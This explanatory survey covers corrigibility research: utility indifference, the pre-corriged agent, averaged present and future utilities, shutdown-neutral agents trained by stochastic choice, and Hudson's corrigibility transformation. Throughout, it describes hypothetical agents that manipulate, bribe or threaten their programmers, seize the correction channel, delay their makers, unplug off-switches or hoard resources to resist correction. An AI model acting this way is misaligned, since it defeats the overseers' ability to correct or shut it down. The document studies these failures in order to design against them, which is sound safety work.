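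In the 2015 workshop paper, Armstrong illustrates the manipulation with an agent that is 50–50 on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it foresees that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get someone to confirm that cake was right.

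Such an agent could get the answer it wants without lying. It could choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, or word the question in a leading way. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

Because Q stays the same whether the makers want more staples or fewer, the pre-corriged agent gains nothing by persuading them to switch between the two, but it can still gain by steering them from staples to nails. The workshop paper gives a related example. Suppose the agent knows that either cakes or deaths will be three times as easy to produce as the other, but not yet which. It also knows that its programmers, if asked, would say the harder one is right. Each answer is equally likely, yet the agent again avoids asking, because asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong concludes that keeping the overall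 odds even is not enough, and that an agent must be unable to shift the expected probability of any value *given any fact*.

Indifference removes an agent's motive to steer changes to its goal, but only for the kinds of update the designers built it to cover. Later posts also address steering directly. *All the indifference designs* mentions penalizing an agent for changing the probability that it will be corrected, and *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes scoring an agent by the goal it would have been given had it not acted.

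### Looking after the means of correction

The lottery seems to give the agent a reason to protect the channel through which its makers correct it. If the agent has saved £5 and never learns the result of the draw, it can only guess whether to make or destroy staples, and its expected score from staples is zero. Learning the result is worth 5C, so if the agent can learn it only through that channel, it should be willing to pay to keep the channel working.

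But if the draw can arrive only with the signal to change, an indifferent agent plans as if neither will ever arrive, so it has no reason to save. For the agent to save, the draw has to reach it by a route that indifference doesn't cover, such as the observation of a distant galaxy that Armstrong uses for the pure resource gatherer. The agent then has a reason to protect its telescope, but it still has no reason to protect the makers' channel.

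The lottery also doesn't help with the machinery on the building site. Machines that keep running after a shutdown lower v by a million, but they also raise −v by a million. An automatic brake prevents both, so its average value under Q is zero, and the pre-corriged agent leaves it out to save one unit of u. The agent would build a brake that it could choose whether to use once it knew its goal, because that would be worth 500,000C on average. But an agent that has been shut down can't choose anything, so it needs an automatic brake.

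### Correcting an agent that has been saving

By the evening in the £10 example, the indifferent agent has ten paperclips and no money. The pre-corriged agent has £5 or £10 left, which is what its makers wanted, since its new goal can use the money. But the savings are dangerous if something goes wrong with the correction. Soares and colleagues introduce corrigibility by observing that more capable systems may have options that let them resist their programmers, and money and machines provide such options. If the makers get the compensation wrong, a pre-corriged agent has more resources to resist with, and if they install a faulty v, the faulty agent still has the savings.

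Some corrections may also threaten the agent's savings. With C = 1, the £5 is worth five points to the agent, so if its makers try to take the money back in a way that indifference doesn't cover, it will give up almost five points' worth of paperclips to stop them. An indifferent agent objects to losing money it could spend on paperclips too. But the pre-corriged agent also cares about staples, nails and whatever else P includes, so it has more to lose and will resist harder the higher C is.

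Armstrong's symmetry also affects what the agent acquires. If v rewards curing patients, Q gives equal weight to making them ill, so the agent will pay twice as much for a laboratory that can do either as for one that can only cure, even if it knows its makers will never ask it to harm anyone. The Arbital article on utility indifference draws a general rule from the failure of another formula: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

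## Other ways to make an agent respect its later goals

Five months after proposing the pre-corriged agent, Armstrong returned to the problem in *Predicted corrigibility pareto improvements* (18 August 2015), which looks for plans that do better by either the agent's current goal or its later one without doing worse by the other. An indifferent agent that mines rubies today and will mine sapphires tomorrow does nothing today to prepare for the sapphires, however little effort it would take. It also doesn't hurry to finish its work with the rubies, because it plans as if it will mine them forever.

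### Helping the later goal at no cost to the present one

The ordinary indifferent algorithm, A, assigns probability pᵢ to its makers switching it to the utility function vᵢ at midnight. Armstrong's modified algorithm, B, may depart from A's plan if the expected values of u and Σ pᵢvᵢ are both at least as high as they would be under A. B estimates both using the true probability of the switch. One version of B then maximises u without lowering the later utilities, and another does the reverse.

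A commenter objected that A already maximises u, so B could hardly ever act differently without lowering it. Armstrong replied that A maximises u only on the false assumption that its goal will never change. Suppose u counts rubies deposited in a bank. A is still filling its bag when its goal changes at midnight, and it has deposited nothing. B knows about the change and gets to the bank in time. B can also spend part of the day looking for sapphires and still bank more rubies than A.

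B also refuses to make the million-pound loan. It knows that the borrower will almost certainly never have to repay, so keeping the money is better for producing both paperclips and staples.

Staples are harder to protect. If a trader offers one paperclip for the agent's 100 staples, A accepts. Refusing would leave B one paperclip short of A, so B may refuse only if it can gain a paperclip elsewhere. It often can, because A wastes effort on projects that will produce results only after midnight. But the version of B that maximises u has no reason to give up this gain to keep the staples. It only has to leave as many staples as A would, which is none, so it sells them too.

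The version that maximises v keeps the staples but has the opposite fault. The worse A would have done, the less B has to do for its present goal. If A would have banked no rubies, B can spend the whole day on sapphires without breaking the rule.

B may also not be indifferent to correction. The compensation still works at midnight, but before then B estimates u and v themselves, without compensation. If the makers came an hour late, B could collect more rubies. It would lose an hour of sapphire mining but could make up for that by collecting sapphires early. Both conditions would then hold, so B would have a motive to delay its makers and the rule would allow it. The usual compensation would remove the motive, but it would also make B plan as if midnight never came, so B would behave like A again.

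Armstrong had also hoped to stop the loan with methods for identifying agents and subagents. A designer who could define "the agent" could forbid deals that depend on its goals. But the borrower might promise to repay if a certain machine in a warehouse is still making paperclips, so the ban would have to cover that machine and anything else the agent builds. Armstrong posted "Detecting agents and subagents" on the same day as the pre-corriged agent. His index, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, also lists "The subagent problem is really hard" from September 2015 and a "preliminary analysis" of the problem from January 2016.

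### Averaging present and future utilities

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers how people should make choices that will change what they want. He recommends maximising a weighted average of the utilities of one's present and future selves. Simon Goldstein applies this rule to the paperclip maximiser in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a draft for a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

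In Goldstein's example, the agent has made 500 paperclips and will make 500 more if it keeps its goal. If it accepts a new goal, it will make 500 staples instead, and the new utility function gives ten points per staple. An ordinary maximiser compares 1,000 paperclips with 500 and refuses. Goldstein's agent gives its present and future utilities equal weight. If it keeps its goal, both are 1,000. If it switches, its present utility is 500 and its future utility is 5,000. The average is 2,750, so it accepts the new goal.

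The agent accepts the switch only because staples score so highly. If each staple were worth one point, switching would average 500 points and the agent would refuse. At three points each, it would be indifferent. Goldstein calls the extra points "sweetening" and says that the agent must also trust its makers to install the function they promise.

This agent protects finished staples better than the pre-corriged agent does. If it knows it will want staples tomorrow, and each will score one point, it values a staple as much as a paperclip today, so it won't sell 100 staples for one paperclip. But it will also start making staples today. If each staple will score ten points, and staples cost the same to make as paperclips, it will make only staples. Its paperclips are still at risk tomorrow. Goldstein assumes that the later agent gives no weight to its past utilities, since otherwise they would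 limit how far its makers could change it. A trader who comes back the next day can therefore buy all the paperclips for one staple.

The sweetening also gives an agent that scores one point per paperclip a reason to get itself altered so that it scores ten. If only its makers can alter it, it has a reason to manipulate them. Pettigrew noticed a similar problem in people. If you give all your selves equal weight, you might have to choose whichever career would best mould your values to fit it. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from your present ones.

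Goldstein works out how much less. Let α be the weight on the present utility. The agent is indifferent between switching and staying if

500α + 5,000(1 − α) = 1,000

which gives α = 8/9. If each staple scored 100 points, α would have to be 98/99.

These weights are right only while the agent's prospects stay the same. Suppose a machine breaks, and the agent can now make only 400 more paperclips. Keeping its goal is now worth 900, but switching is still worth 1,000, so the agent wants its makers to correct it. Soares and colleagues found the same fault in a case where their agent wins a lottery. If the designers recalculated α after every such event, so that switching always scored the same as keeping the goal, the agent's score would depend only on the paperclips it could make if it kept its goal. Stored staples would add nothing to that score, so the agent would again sell them for one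 paperclip.

Goldstein also proposes penalising effort. The agent uses the average to judge actions that take little effort, and its present utility alone to judge the rest. Makers who want to change the agent's goal can offer it an easy way to accept. Manipulating them would take a lot of computation, so the agent would see no gain in it. Goldstein admits that the agent might still make many small, easy attempts at manipulation, and suggests limiting the sweetening as well. The penalty also limits preparation. Turning down a bad offer for staples is easy, but writing a safe halt for heavy machinery may count as effortful, and the agent would then judge the work by u alone and skip it.

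Koen Holtman asked how anyone would measure effort. Goldstein suggested counting computations or basic actions, but called both ideas sketchy. Holtman mainly criticised the draft's claim that utility indifference is piecemeal because each new goal would need fresh adjustments. He replied that this limit comes from the mathematics of Soares and colleagues, and that other indifference designs handle repeated changes. He cited his own *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), in which the agent has a permanent "container" reward function that refers at each step to a "payload" function. Authorised people can replace the payload function through an input terminal. Holtman is right about repeated changes, since Armstrong's 2015 formula already carried a constant forward from one change to the next.

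### When preparing for the next goal is the fault

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which designers want an agent to ignore its later goal. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can judge this by sight with two-thirds accuracy. Humans check 1% of visitors, and the robot loses a point if they find a mistake or if it asks for identification. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without one.

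If the robot maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. An agent that averages its present and future utilities would do the same. With a seamless transition between the two jobs, the corrective reward cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar, so it judges visitors by their looks.

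Armstrong's pre-corriged agent would also pass this test. A wristband is worth a point if the robot will be rewarded for serving people who wear one, and nothing if it will be rewarded for the opposite, because it can then decline to serve. A bare wrist is worth nothing in the first case and a point in the second. If the robot gives the two cases equal weight, it has no reason to prefer either a wristband or a bare wrist.

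Armstrong and O’Rourke also point out that the seamless transition is not stable, because an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expectation of the new reward. In the notation of u and v, the agent's expected score at the transition is then

E(u) + εE(v)

where ε is a small number. This would give the agent a slight interest in its staples. If ε is 0.01, 100 staples are worth one paperclip, so the trader has to offer more than that. But an agent that expects to make 1,000 staples after the change also gains ten points from the change itself, and so has a small reason to bring it about. The two think that the agent would probably still behave as their theorem requires. They hope that later research will go beyond indifference, to agents that actively help people improve their rewards.

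In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reward an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks. If one of those tasks needs staples, selling them lowers the reward. But the reward also gives the agent a motive to stop other people from doing anything irreversible. They therefore count only the tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, this avoided interference, and it prevented harmful side effects better than penalising irreversible actions did. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli continued this line of work in 2022 by analysing agents that learn their reward late.

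### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem apply to agents that can rank every pair of outcomes, and he proposes training agents that can't. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls the rule for these agents "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Under this rule, the agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The paper defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

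In their main experiment, an agent moves around a small grid containing walls and coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four moves, unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best plan collects the 2 coin in a short run and the 3 coin in a long one. Ten agents received an ordinary reward, equal to the value of each coin they collected. For another ten, the reward for a coin of value c was

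λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run in a series of 64, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9. If an agent has completed eight long runs and two short ones, the formula multiplies its reward by about 0.73 for another long run and 1.37 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

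After 2,048 series, the averages were:

| | Ordinary reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pressing the button | near 1 | near 0.5 |
| Neutrality (randomness of run length, at most 1) | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness (share of available coin value collected) | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The second group learned to collect coins about as quickly as the first. In another grid, where one coin was worth 1 and the value of the other varied from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even without the division by m.

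An agent that presses a button half the time may still resist people who try to switch it off. Thornley and colleagues argue that resisting wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would be like deciding something by a coin toss and then paying to bias the coin. The argument needs further assumptions, including that resisting shutdown always has some disadvantage for the agent, and they call it somewhat speculative. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such agents decide as if they can't affect how long they will run. Very unlikely events can then dominate their choices, which may make them either much less useful or incorrigible.

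The rule doesn't directly apply to a change of goals. If an agent will run for a year whether or not its makers switch it from paperclips to staples, the two futures have the same length, so the agent may prefer the one with more paperclips and resist the switch. Its makers could instead shut it down and restart it with the new goal. Goldstein sees three drawbacks to relying on shutdown: the agent might hide its goals beforehand, its makers might need to study it while they change it, and switching off a system that runs a hospital or a power grid could do harm. The rule also doesn't protect the staples. For a run of any given length, the agent prefers 101 paperclips to 100, so it sells all its staples for one more paperclip.

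### The dispute of 2025

On 30 September 2025 the forum user Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces parts of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In them, MIRI describes its search for an AI that switches between two utility functions when someone presses a button, and doesn't try to control the button. Its workshops with mathematicians produced no really good idea. One kind of solution makes the AI act as if nobody can press the button. Such an AI would have a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks always led to a press. Since it treats a press as impossible, it would then treat setbacks as impossible too.

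A commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagreed that the problem was open, arguing that Armstrong's indifference, with a known tweak, "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching utilities. In the comment's example, Bob is travelling to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when someone presses it, he gets an extra £10, so he expects to earn the same as before. The compensation depends on his position and the traffic at that moment. If a traffic jam has already cost him £5, a press won't recover that money, so he has no reason to frighten Alice into pressing the button.

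The commenter adds that Bob won't spend even one extra second to take a route that passes near both places. Suppose a one-minute detour would bring him 15 minutes closer to the cathedral. The detour costs him £1 if nobody presses the button, and if somebody does, the adjustment cancels any gain. Bob loses nothing by ignoring the detour, but Alice has to wait longer for him to reach the cathedral. For the same reason, he won't spend a minute replacing the battery in the receiver he uses to detect the press.

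By August 2026 nobody had replied directly to this comment. MIRI's extracts require more than the comment offers, namely an AI that preserves the code for switching and installs the same button in any robots it builds. As in the building-site example, indifference alone gives the AI no motive to do either.

Other commenters questioned MIRI's assumption that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. One suggested Thornley's incomplete preferences as an alternative. This commenter warned that such an agent also needs a rule for choosing between options it can't rank, and that only some rules would leave it willing to shut down. Another thought that even maximisers could be made more corrigible than MIRI believed, and recommended Hudson's work.

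### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's method lets the agent freely refuse correction but gives it a reason to accept. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to accept any update that arrives. It scores the action by how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent rejected updates, even when it actually accepts them. Accepting adds a small bonus, δ, to the score. The agent maximises only this immediate score, so it has no reason to reject an update just because the update will end its work on the original goal.

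Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 points, its makers are about to stop it, and it can unplug its off-switch but would lose 1 point by doing so.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | **10** | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | **10 + δ** |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9 + δ |

An agent transformed by Hudson's method does its task and lets its developers stop it. It has no reason to unplug the off switch, because that would lose it a point of reward and it could refuse to be stopped without losing any. Hudson notes that this works only if blocking updates reduces the agent's reward, so developers have to design the update channel to ensure that it does. An extension of the method gives the agent a reason to pass the same disposition on to any agents it creates, which utility indifference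 doesn't do.

The ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* reports tests in gridworlds and on language models that wrote code, with the new goal supplied in the prompt. The systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no updates came. Commenters on Hudson's forum post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, object that the method assumes agents choose actions for their causal effects, which trained systems may not do. They also object that developers have to estimate how well each action would serve the original, uncorrected goal, which may be feasible only in a simulation.

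Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, but the proof covers only rewards up to the first signal to update, not what the agent will have left for its new goal. If a trader offers one paperclip for 100 staples on the evening before the change, the transformed agent evaluates the offer as if it were going to reject the update, and accepts.
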